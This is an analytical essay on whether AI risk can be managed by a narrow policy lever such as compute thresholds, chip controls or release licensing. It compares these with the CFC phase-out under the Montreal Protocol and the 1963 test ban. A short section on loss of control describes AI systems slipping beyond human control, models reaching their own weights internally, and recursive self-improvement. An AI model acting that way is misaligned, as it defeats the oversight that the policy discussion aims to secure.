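# Whether AI risk has a bounded policy lever comparable to the CFC phase-out

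## What a bounded lever is, and which parts of AI it could act on

Governments have sometimes addressed a global danger by controlling one narrow thing. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a short list of industrial chemicals that a few firms made and that were destroying the ozone layer. The test-ban treaty of 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, which cut radioactive fallout without requiring any country to give up its bombs. Governments have found no such narrow control for carbon dioxide, because it comes from power stations, cars, boilers, cement works and cleared forests, so climate policy has had to cover most of the economy.

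A bounded lever is a rule that removes most of a harm by restricting one act, without reordering the economy. The act is easy to define and count, and few actors perform it. The CFC phase-out was such a lever. The candidates for artificial intelligence (AI) are limits on the computation used to build a model, licences for the companies that build the largest models, and controls on the specialised chips they need. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, published an outline for a law that would restrict particular steps in building advanced models. Representative Greg Casar replied that Congress should ban AI "too powerful for humans to control" altogether, Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

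### Five tests

A rule has to do well on five counts to qualify as a bounded lever:

1. The law can name the act precisely.
2. Few actors do it.
3. Outsiders can check whether they are doing it.
4. Stopping it removes most of the harm.
5. People can afford to stop.

The ban on leaded petrol meets the test for a bounded lever. For decades refiners mixed a lead compound into petrol to make engines run smoothly, and car exhaust spread the lead through city air. The additive is a specific chemical, there are few refineries, and an inspector can test a sample from any pump. Petrol was also the main source of airborne lead in most cities. After the ban, motorists kept driving and paid slightly more for fuel.

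A ban on careless driving is not a bounded lever. Most countries rightly have such a ban, but carelessness has no clear definition, nearly every driver is careless now and then, and the police see very few of these lapses. If the ban could be enforced, it would do well on the remaining tests, because careful driving is a small burden and would prevent a great many deaths. Road safety has had to come from many measures at once, such as seat belts, crash barriers, alcohol limits and better brakes.

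These working tests come from comparing the ozone treaty, the test ban and climate policy, not from an established theory of regulation. Because the list was drawn up with the ozone treaty in mind, it favors that treaty, and the treaty's passing proves little. The tests are also matters of degree, since "few" might mean five firms or fifty. They do distinguish how narrow a rule is from how little it costs, two independent features that people tend to conflate when they praise the CFC phase-out.

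### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is one at or near the most capable level of its time. Making one begins with hardware. Some firms design AI chips, others fabricate and test them, and data centre owners install thousands of them, wired together to work on a single problem. Developers own these machines or, more often, rent them from cloud companies (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). "Compute" means the computing power used to train or run an AI system or, loosely, the chips themselves.

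The developer then carries out a training run. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and training sets them through repeated calculation over data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, the main stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then train the model further by showing it examples from a particular field, or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and test it between rounds.

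Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs. The developer usually wraps the model in other software before customers use it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, filters and web access. Customers may use the system over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's machines. In an open-weight release, the developer instead publishes the weights, so anyone can run or alter the model and nobody can recall it. Companies also run new models internally, sometimes to help build the next one.

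A single inference uses far less compute than a training run, but users make so many requests that inference already used most AI compute, according to Sastry and colleagues in 2024. Newer "reasoning" systems raise inference's share further because they use extra compute on intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data, while recent gains have come increasingly from this technique and from further training.

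The standard unit for the size of a training run is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one elementary calculation on numbers in the format that computers typically use for fractions. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines the term as any mathematical operation or assignment involving such numbers. Total FLOP measures how much calculation a run performs, whereas FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second and performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks. It would take more in practice, because chips seldom sustain their rated speed.

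### Four points where a rule could act

A rule could act on chips, on training, on release or on use.

For chips, the main instrument so far is the export control, a national rule that requires a licence to send certain goods to certain buyers or countries. The American rules of October 2022, updated a year later, barred selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, but not gaming chips, and restricted the machinery for making them. A control on shipments does not by itself prevent somebody abroad from renting the same chips over the internet. Amodei's proposal would cut off remote Chinese access to data centres as well as shipments, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Balwit, who worked at Anthropic, proposed another option in Asterisk in 2023, a registry in which an agency would record who owns each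 advanced chip, much as states do for cars.

Rules on training have mostly taken the form of a compute threshold, a quantity of training compute above which legal duties or a ban apply. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the text of July 2026, sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than that has "high impact capabilities", though they can also designate a model below the threshold and can change the threshold as methods and hardware improve. Executive Order 14110, which the Biden administration issued in October 2023 and a later administration revoked, set a reporting duty at 10²⁶. It also required owners to report any large cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, enough to finish a run of 10²⁶ in under twelve days at full speed.

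Regulators who set a compute threshold have to decide which compute to count. Heim and Koessler favored counting only pre-training, partly because further training at the time usually took around 1% as much compute. The preamble to the EU AI Act also counts further training and the generation of synthetic training data. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities and gives no compute figure, because the frontier keeps changing.

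A threshold determines who a rule covers, but not what they must do. In the EU, a developer above the threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard against theft, but it doesn't have to wait for permission. Licensing would require an authority's permission before an activity starts or continues. A government could license the purchase of large amounts of compute, the training run, or the release of the finished model. Amodei's outline comes close to licensing at release, with independent tests and a government power to block models that fail them. Release is a convenient point to regulate because few companies release frontier models, and each does so on a known date. However, a check at release would miss stolen models, which thieves can use without a release.

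The use of AI models is much harder to regulate. Individual copies of a model can run on modest hardware, and Sastry and colleagues doubt that anyone could find every relevant one. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) notes that the EU threshold and the American order attached duties to training but none to inference, and then rates twenty methods for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. Fifteen use technology that large commercial providers already run, but they depend on the provider's cooperation. None of the twenty was rated adequate against a capable state running the model itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, though a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two.

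### Which danger, which lever

"AI risk" covers dangers that have little in common beyond the technology. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort them by who or what is responsible, because the cause helps show where to intervene, though they warn that many real cases mix causes. For choosing a lever, the useful division is between misuse for weapons or cyberattacks, loss of human control, and diffuse harms such as job loss or disinformation.

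In misuse, a person sets out to do damage and the AI system helps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether people can misuse a system this way depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. If so, a rule on release suits this risk well while only a few companies hold models with the capability. Open weights weaken such a rule, because users can remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored. Small specialised models also weaken it, because they can be dangerous without much compute. The American order allowed for this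 by setting its threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of its general threshold.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. It can happen without anyone intending harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged in February that AI systems then lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. By the end of November, Common Dreams was reporting warnings from industry employees who feared their newest models were already becoming too powerful to control.

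A rule on release may come too late for this danger. A model can cause trouble while it is still inside the company, where, as Sastry and colleagues point out, it may have easier access to private code and to its own weights, so the lever would have to act on training or internal use. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop more advanced ones, and Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version. He is targeting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors. Although this is a rule on use, it would cover only one use by a handful of firms and would not affect the public's requests. It is harder to check from outside, since an inspector can count chips more easily than establish what a company's staff have asked a model to do.

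Diffuse harms build up from very many ordinary acts. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. No single model or training run is responsible for any such decline, which results from the product working as intended, as when a firm uses it to employ fewer copywriters. Disinformation does have culprits, which is why the same report classes manipulation as malicious use. But it would be hard to regulate for much the same reason as job loss, because a great many people can produce it with cheap, widely available models. Halting the next large training run would leave those models in use. The World Internet Conference recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment for effects that accumulate slowly, and reserves capability thresholds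 and testing before deployment for dangers that could be widespread and hard to reverse.

A severe enough limit on chips would affect all of these dangers, because they all depend on compute. But the same kind of hardware also runs internet search, voice recognition and translation for billions of people. A limit strict enough to slow job losses would cut into those services, so it could well fail the test of whether people can stop without serious hardship. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale and non-AI computing, and would reserve compute controls for risks grave enough to justify acting before any harm occurs.

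## How the CFC phase-out worked

Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons in the late 1920s, and over the following decades manufacturers put them into refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. They suited these uses because they do not burn, are barely toxic and hardly react with anything. The same stability made them dangerous, because almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down and they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where a thin layer of ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), a UN-backed review by about 230 scientists, gives the common refrigerant CFC-12 a lifetime of more than a hundred years.

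In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what happens to the gas up there. Ultraviolet light splits a chlorine atom (Cl) off the CFC molecule. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃), and then loses it again to a free oxygen atom:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it, which is how a trace gas can thin the whole layer. This was a calculation, though, and nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone.

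Some governments restricted CFCs on the strength of the calculation alone, before any global deal. Jehn's review of the academic literature on the treaty lists the United States, Canada, Norway, Sweden and Finland, which acted mostly because their own citizens were worried. Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union, all major producers, resisted. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore required no cuts, and its members agreed only to cooperate on research and share data, which was much easier to accept.

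Two months later Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over their station at Halley Bay now thinned each spring to about a third below its level in earlier decades. Nobody had predicted a loss of that size. Clouds in the very cold polar winter convert chlorine into a reactive form, and the returning sunlight sets off the destruction. Scientists had not confirmed this when governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, so the signatories were acting on a strong suspicion.

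### What the treaty counted

The first list had a group of five CFCs and a group of three halons, which are related compounds containing bromine. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex A* gives each chemical an ozone-depleting potential, the amount of ozone a kilogram destroys compared with a kilogram of CFC-11.

| Chemical | Main uses | Ozone-depleting potential |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | Insulating foam, spray cans | 1.0 |
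| CFC-12 | Refrigerators, car air conditioners, spray cans | 1.0 |
| CFC-113 | Solvent for cleaning electronics | 0.8 |
| CFC-114 | Spray cans, some refrigeration | 1.0 |
| CFC-115 | Refrigerant blends | 0.6 |
| Halon-1211 | Portable fire extinguishers | 3.0 |
| Halon-1301 | Fixed fire-suppression systems | 10.0 |
| Halon-2402 | Fire extinguishers | 6.0 |

The original schedule was modest. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* capped each country's yearly consumption of the controlled CFCs at its 1986 level from July 1989. The cap fell to 80% of that level in July 1993 and to 50% in July 1998. Halons were only frozen, starting in 1992. National production had the same caps, plus an allowance of 10% (later 15%) of the 1986 level, which producers could use to supply poorer countries or concentrate output in fewer plants.

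"Consumption" had a special meaning. The text in UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) defines it as production plus imports minus exports, with each quantity multiplied by the chemical's ozone-depleting potential. For one group of chemicals:

consumption = sum of [potential × (production + imports − exports)]

Suppose a country made 10,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986, imported 2,000 tonnes of CFC-11, and exported 3,000 tonnes of its CFC-12.

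- Production: (10,000 × 1.0) + (5,000 × 0.8) = 14,000 weighted tonnes
- Consumption: 14,000 + 2,000 − 3,000 = 13,000 weighted tonnes

By July 1993 this country has to cut production to 11,200 weighted tonnes and consumption to 10,400, leaving aside the extra allowance. It could meet both limits by cutting 3,500 tonnes of CFC-113, which has a weight of 0.8 and so counts as 2,800 weighted tonnes. Production would then be 11,200 and consumption 10,200. Cutting 2,800 tonnes of CFC-12 would have the same effect, and the country can choose whichever cut is easier for its industry. Cutting halons wouldn't help it meet its CFC limits, because the two groups are counted separately.

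Negotiators argued over whether to limit production or consumption, and ended up limiting both. If they had limited only consumption, a producer could have kept its factories running at full output for export. Limiting only production would have favored the countries that already had factories over those that bought from them.

All of these quantities can be measured at a factory or a customs post. The CFCs escaped from millions of spray cans, refrigerators and foam panels, sometimes within seconds and sometimes after thirty years. To limit the leaks directly, a government would have needed to track each old refrigerator until it was scrapped. This is still hard to do. VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports one expert's estimate that equipment in Vietnam held about 49,000 tonnes of newer refrigerants in 2024, and the country still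 has few systems for collecting them. The treaty avoids this problem by counting the gas once, when it is made. Any gas that isn't destroyed eventually reaches the air, so limiting production also limits leaks, after a delay.

The drafters also kept the count simple by counting a cylinder of CFC-12 that crossed a border as an import, but not the CFC-12 sealed inside a finished refrigerator. That CFC-12 stayed in the total of the country that had filled the refrigerator, so customs officers did not have to estimate the contents of every appliance.

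### What held the rule in place

With so few producers, a small group of governments could bring the treaty into force. It needed only eleven ratifications, as long as those countries accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. The United States, Japan, the Soviet Union and most of the European Community had ratified by the end of 1988, and the treaty took effect on 1 January 1989.

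Members could also tighten the schedule without negotiating a new treaty. Article 2 lets them change the size and timing of cuts to listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote, provided that the majority accounts for at least half of all members' consumption. The change binds every member six months later, including those that voted against it. As early as 1990 they used this power to bring the 50% cut forward from 1998 to January 1995 (the Marine Mammal Commission's compendium of treaties reprints the amended text), and in 1992 they agreed that richer countries would end CFC production by 1996.

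The treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join. From 1990 members could not import the listed chemicals from non-members. The treaty also provided for a ban on importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators, and for a study of whether to restrict goods made with them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. Members were to discourage the sale of CFC technology to non-members and give no new subsidies for it. A non-member could avoid the import bans only by showing that it was following the treaty's rules.

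From 1993 a member's exports to outsiders also stopped counting as a deduction. If the imaginary country above had been sending 1,000 of its 3,000 exported tonnes to a non-member, its consumption would rise from 10,200 to 11,200 weighted tonnes, over its limit of 10,400. It would then have a good reason to find another customer or press the old one to join. Jehn, drawing on a paper by Scott Barrett, argues that the pressure to join grew with each new member, because outsiders could barely obtain the chemicals once the main producers had joined. The argument is plausible, but universal membership alone cannot prove it, because poorer countries were also being offered time and money.

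The 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol let a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person a year delay each step by ten years, and meanwhile increase its use up to that amount. A country of 50 million people could have gone up to 15,000 weighted tonnes a year. Rwanda was among the countries that used the extra time, and it phased out CFCs in 2010, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*.

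The Montreal Protocol's original members promised only to "facilitate" aid for substitutes, which many poorer governments found too vague. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay for poorer ones to switch to other chemicals. The fund received a record $965 million for 2024–2026. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated that it would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). In November 2026 governments settled on $695 million. According to allAfrica, $335 million of this was carried over from earlier years.

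### The unexpected CFC-11

Each government reports its own figures within nine months of the end of the year. The 1987 text did not provide for inspections, and it left the procedure for dealing with violations to the members' first meeting. If a government did not know about a factory, or chose to ignore it, its report would still look fine. The independent check came from scientists who had been sampling the air since the 1970s for their own reasons.

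CFC-11 decays in the atmosphere at a known rate, so if its only source is old foam and equipment, its concentration should fall at a predictable pace. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, and his colleagues reported that the fall had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year (give or take 5,000), or roughly a quarter. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which suggested a source in the north. The team estimated that changes in the circulation of the stratosphere might account for up to half of the apparent rise. New, unreported production was the most likely explanation for the rest.

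Remote stations can detect emissions but can't identify their source, so finding it required stations downwind of industry. Matthew Rigby and colleagues used two, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. On some days the air there comes off the ocean and is clean, and on others it has crossed eastern China. The researchers ran weather models backwards to trace where the air in each polluted sample had been, then worked out which pattern of emissions best explained the measurements. In 2019 they reported that eastern mainland China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40% to 60% of the global rise.

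Global emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the level before the rise, according to a later paper by Montzka's group. Axios' *UN report* (2023) describes the source as mainly factories in northeastern China and the decline since 2018 as significant. Chinese authorities had begun inspecting foam makers after the findings became public. The remaining emissions came largely from old foam, and nobody can measure those separately, so NOAA's assessment concludes that the uncertainties are too large to tell whether all of the unexpected emissions have stopped. The origin of a large part of the rise was never established.

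The episode is good evidence that outsiders can check the CFC ban, but the check can be slow. About six years passed between the start of the rise and the first publication. Finding the region depended on having stations in the right places, which was partly luck. The network has large blind spots, which limit scientists' ability to trace emissions from many regions, according to NOAA's assessment. New sites help, as when *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* looked for carbon tetrachloride, another controlled chemical, from a university campus in Hangzhou and a mountain in the same province. These sites were more sensitive than the station on Jeju to emissions from several eastern provinces, including Anhui, Jiangxi and Fujian. Members adopted a decision on better regional monitoring in November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

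Emissions can grow even when no one violates the treaty, because its amended definition of production subtracts any amount that a factory uses up entirely as feedstock, meaning as an ingredient of another chemical (University of Oslo, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*). Governments assumed that only 0.5% of this material would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the losses at about 3.6%, and reports that feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 instead of shrinking. The researchers estimate that this could delay the recovery of the ozone layer over the middle latitudes by seven years, with a range of six to eleven (Down To Earth, *Repair delayed*, 2026). Governments discussed feedstocks at the November 2025 meeting but did not agree on anything.

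### From eight chemicals to about a hundred

The list of controlled ozone-depleting chemicals has grown to about a hundred. Some, such as carbon tetrachloride and the solvent methyl chloroform, were missing from the first list. Others were replacements for CFCs, such as hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage because they mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere, but still do some. NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019), a consolidated text, has separate articles for HCFCs, methyl bromide and several other groups.

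Each addition meant a new negotiation with new people. Methyl bromide, a poison that farmers used to sterilise soil, was the hardest. American growers argued that they couldn't do without it, Jehn writes, and the members accepted an exemption wherever a ban would cause "significant market disruption". That vague wording delayed the phase-out by several years, although research at the time suggested that replacing the chemical would be fairly easy. Airlines have kept halon-1301 even longer. It was on the original list of eight, and its use in civil aviation was still on the agenda in July 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

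The treaty still does not cover some causes of ozone loss. One is nitrous oxide, which comes mainly from farming, and Jehn attributes its omission to the strength of the farm lobby. Another is dichloromethane, a short-lived industrial solvent whose emissions are growing.

The largest extension of the treaty, the Kigali Amendment, had little to do with ozone. Governments adopted it in October 2016 to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which manufacturers had used to replace HCFCs. HFCs contain no chlorine and barely affect the ozone layer, but many of them warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. The five on the treaty's first list have between 4,750 and 10,900 times the effect of carbon dioxide over a century, according to NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that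 Deplete the Ozone Layer Annexes* (2019). By reducing CFCs, the original treaty had already slowed global warming, mostly as a side effect.

The Kigali Amendment weights each gas by its warming effect, much as the 1987 Montreal Protocol weighted gases by their effect on ozone. Its aim is more modest, since limited use may continue after the last cut. India, for example, must freeze its HFCs in 2028, then cut them by 10% in 2032 and 85% in 2047 (The Indian Express, *The Kigali Amendment at 10*, 2026). If every country complies, the amendment should avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. Each country had to ratify it separately because it added new chemicals and did not just tighten the schedule for old ones. By November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 members had done so.

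HFC-23 does not fit this accounting. It is mostly an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, so there are no sales to count. The treaty's current Article 3 instead requires countries to add up HFC-23 emissions at each plant, including leaks from equipment and vents, which is the kind of counting negotiators avoided in 1987. The results have been poor. NOAA's 2022 assessment found that global HFC-23 emissions were as much as eight times larger than expected. The mismatch between reports and air measurements was one of the more contentious subjects at the 2025 meeting, according to the IISD, a research institute that covers environmental negotiations, and KT Press reports that it was still a concern a year later.

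### Phase-out and recovery

Governments have eliminated about 99% of controlled ozone-depleting substances, measured by reported production and consumption. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly because gases released before the cuts remain in the atmosphere. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (World Meteorological Organization, WMO, 2025) reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third from their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. On current policies, WMO expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. These dates come from the 2022 assessment, so they exclude the delay that Reimann and colleagues attribute to feedstocks.

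The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, and the 2026 hole, at 10.5 million square miles, was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes American government scientists who attribute the hole's size to an unusually large polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. One of them estimated that the same weather would have produced a hole 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 level. Evidence of recovery is strongest high in the stratosphere and over Antarctica. NOAA's assessment found no sign of recovery yet in the lower stratosphere outside the polar regions. Models predict a small recovery there, and scientists do not know why it has not appeared.

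### How the treaty does on the five tests

The Montreal Protocol is strongest in defining exactly what it regulates. Each controlled substance has a chemical formula, so a laboratory can settle any dispute about what is in a cylinder. Manufacturers still switched twice to unlisted chemicals that were also harmful. Governments kept up because they had a standing procedure for adding chemicals to the list, and because replacements took years to reach the market.

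Few companies made CFCs, though many people and businesses used them. The Montreal Protocol restricted the producers, and users stopped because they could no longer buy CFCs. But there was no physical reason for the number of producers to stay small. CFC-11 is not hard to make, and some people made it illegally in the 2010s, apparently because it was profitable.

Verification of the CFC phase-out is good, but not as good as its reputation. The accounts depend on honest reporting, and air sampling took years to expose a large violation. Still, air sampling can be done without the permission of the country being monitored, which is rare in arms control or trade. A station on Jeju can detect gas from a factory in Shandong whether or not anyone there cooperates.

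Ending CFC production has removed most of the harm, though slowly, because the gases last a long time in the atmosphere. The treaty would have worked less well if ozone loss were irreversible or if the gas already released had done intolerable damage. The original agreement to halve CFC use by 1998 would not have been enough, because chlorine would have kept building up, and members had to tighten the treaty several times before it solved the problem.

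It was also practical to stop using these chemicals, though some were harder to replace than others. Companies such as DuPont had substitutes to sell for most uses, and households went on buying refrigerators. Where a substitute was missing or unproven, governments tended to allow exceptions. They let manufacturers keep using CFCs in asthma inhalers for years, and they still let airlines carry halon-1301 to put out engine fires.

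## The 1963 test ban and climate change as contrasting cases

The ozone treaty limited CFC production but not leaks from old refrigerators, which governments could not measure. American, British and Soviet negotiators had made a similar choice in 1963. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which their governments signed in Moscow that August, banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, largely because the three governments could not agree on how to check for underground tests.

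An underground explosion still breaks the treaty if it spreads "radioactive debris" outside the country's borders, according to the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Without that clause, a government could have covered a surface bomb with a little earth and called the test underground.

### Detecting a test from abroad

People first called for a test ban because of fallout. In 1954 an American test with the energy of 15 million tonnes of TNT contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. Radioactivity rose worldwide after the large American and Soviet test series of 1961 and 1962, and several scientists warned that iodine-131 from the bombs could make milk unsafe.

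The debris that made these tests dangerous also made them easy to detect, because the wind carries it across borders. The United States discovered the first Soviet bomb in August 1949 through routine air sampling over the Pacific, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002). An explosion in the air also produces a flash, a radio pulse and a low-frequency pressure wave. Underwater microphones can pick up the sound of an explosion in the sea from very far away.

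Tests in space were harder to detect because there is no air to carry sound or debris, so detection depends on light and other radiation. An American defence panel concluded in 1962 that detecting them would be difficult. Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* reports that Robert McNamara, who was defence secretary at the time, later recalled military officials arguing that the Soviets could cheat by testing behind the moon. President Kennedy's administration accepted that risk, and over the next decade the United States put better sensors on satellites.

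If a bomb explodes deep enough underground, the rock traps the debris and the main evidence detectable abroad is a tremor. Earthquakes cause tremors too, and about ten a day produce waves as large as those from the first fully contained underground test, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion in 1957, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996). A CTBT is a comprehensive test ban treaty, which would cover all four environments.

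Western and Soviet experts who met in Geneva in 1958 accepted only one way of telling underground nuclear tests from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so every distant station should record an upward jolt first. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations should record a downward jolt first. A clear downward first jolt therefore rules out an explosion. In a weak tremor, background noise can hide the first jolt, and someone would then have to inspect the site for signs of a test to identify the event.

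Further American research then made a ban look harder to monitor. After more tests in late 1958, the US delegation said that the planned monitoring network could reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons, rather than 5. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity might weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. A government panel put the likely reduction at about tenfold. Digging the cavity secretly would also have been hard. An American project to build one for a 0.1-kiloton explosion had spent more than $3.2 million by 1965 without starting construction.

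### Three inspections or seven

The Soviet government regarded inspectors as spies, while the Americans thought a ban without inspections would invite cheating. The Americans first asked for about twenty visits a year to Soviet territory, and by late 1962 had reduced this to eight to ten. In December Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, accepted the principle of inspection and offered two or three.

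Khrushchev seems to have thought that the Americans wanted only a few inspections. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the American negotiator Arthur Dean had held two informal conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviets understood him to have offered two to four inspections. Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten, of which only two had to be in areas without earthquakes. In his reply, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy corrected the figure and promised reasonable precautions against inspectors spying on the way to a site.

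By April 1963 the gap had narrowed to three inspections a year against seven. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963) reproduces a joint letter in which Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that this difference "should not be impossible to resolve" and suggested a quota covering several years. Press reports gave the figure as 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. The two sides had not agreed on how to run an inspection either, and Khrushchev wanted to settle the number before the procedures, while the Western governments wanted the reverse.

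The difference between three and seven did matter. American data from 1962 suggested that 10 to 15 Soviet tremors a year above magnitude 4.75 would remain unidentified. Suppose there were twelve, and inspectors picked sites at random:

| Secret tests among the 12 events | Chance of visiting at least one, with 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 58% |
| 2 | 45% | 85% |
| 3 | 62% | 95% |

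Real inspectors would have done better than this because they would have picked the most suspicious events. Smaller explosions would have been harder to catch because many more tremors were of similar size. Even so, seven visits would have made a programme of several large secret tests very risky, while three would have left a fair chance of getting away with one or two. An analysis in War on the Rocks argues that how much risk of undetected tests to accept was a political judgement rather than a seismological one.

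Domestic politics also divided the two governments. Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where opponents doubted that even seven inspections would be enough. On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer and said he would allow none. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, the American and British envoys recorded that they would have preferred a full ban, but accepted one that covered the other three environments without inspection. Ten days later the negotiators initialled the text, which has no provisions on verification because each country relied on its own instruments.

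Compliance with this narrow ban could be checked, but that was not enough until both sides wanted an agreement. President Eisenhower proposed banning only "policeable" tests in April 1959, and Kennedy and Macmillan proposed an atmospheric ban in 1961. The Soviets rejected both proposals because they left the Americans free to test underground. By 1963 the American and Soviet governments wanted to ease tensions after the Cuban missile crisis, and the American envoy thought Khrushchev also hoped to isolate China.

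### What happened to fallout and to testing

The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from nuclear tests peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and later fell to about 0.005. Natural sources give people about 2.4 millisieverts a year, so even the peak average dose was small, though people near the test sites received far more. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had caused most of the fallout, stopped testing in the air. The treaty does not explain the whole decline, however, since France continued such tests until 1974 and China until 1980.

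Richards and Zavales calculate that six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the thirty years after the 1963 test ban, about one a week. The treaty's supporters were partly responsible for this. To win over the American military chiefs, Kennedy promised an aggressive underground programme and more money for the weapons laboratories. In August 1963, before the Senate had voted, officials were already preparing a series of more powerful underground tests. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

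How well the treaty meets the five criteria for a bounded lever depends on the harm in question. It does well on all five for fallout. The banned explosions were easy to define, only four countries had bombs in 1963, their rivals could detect most violations from abroad, ending the explosions removed nearly all new fallout, and the militaries could accept the result. But the treaty fails the fourth criterion, removing most of the harm, when the harm is the arms race, because scientists could still develop new warheads underground. It was verifiable and acceptable to the militaries because the negotiators had left out underground tests, the hardest part of a full ban. Kimball and Boese think the treaty may even have delayed a full ban, since the end of open-air explosions eased public pressure on governments.

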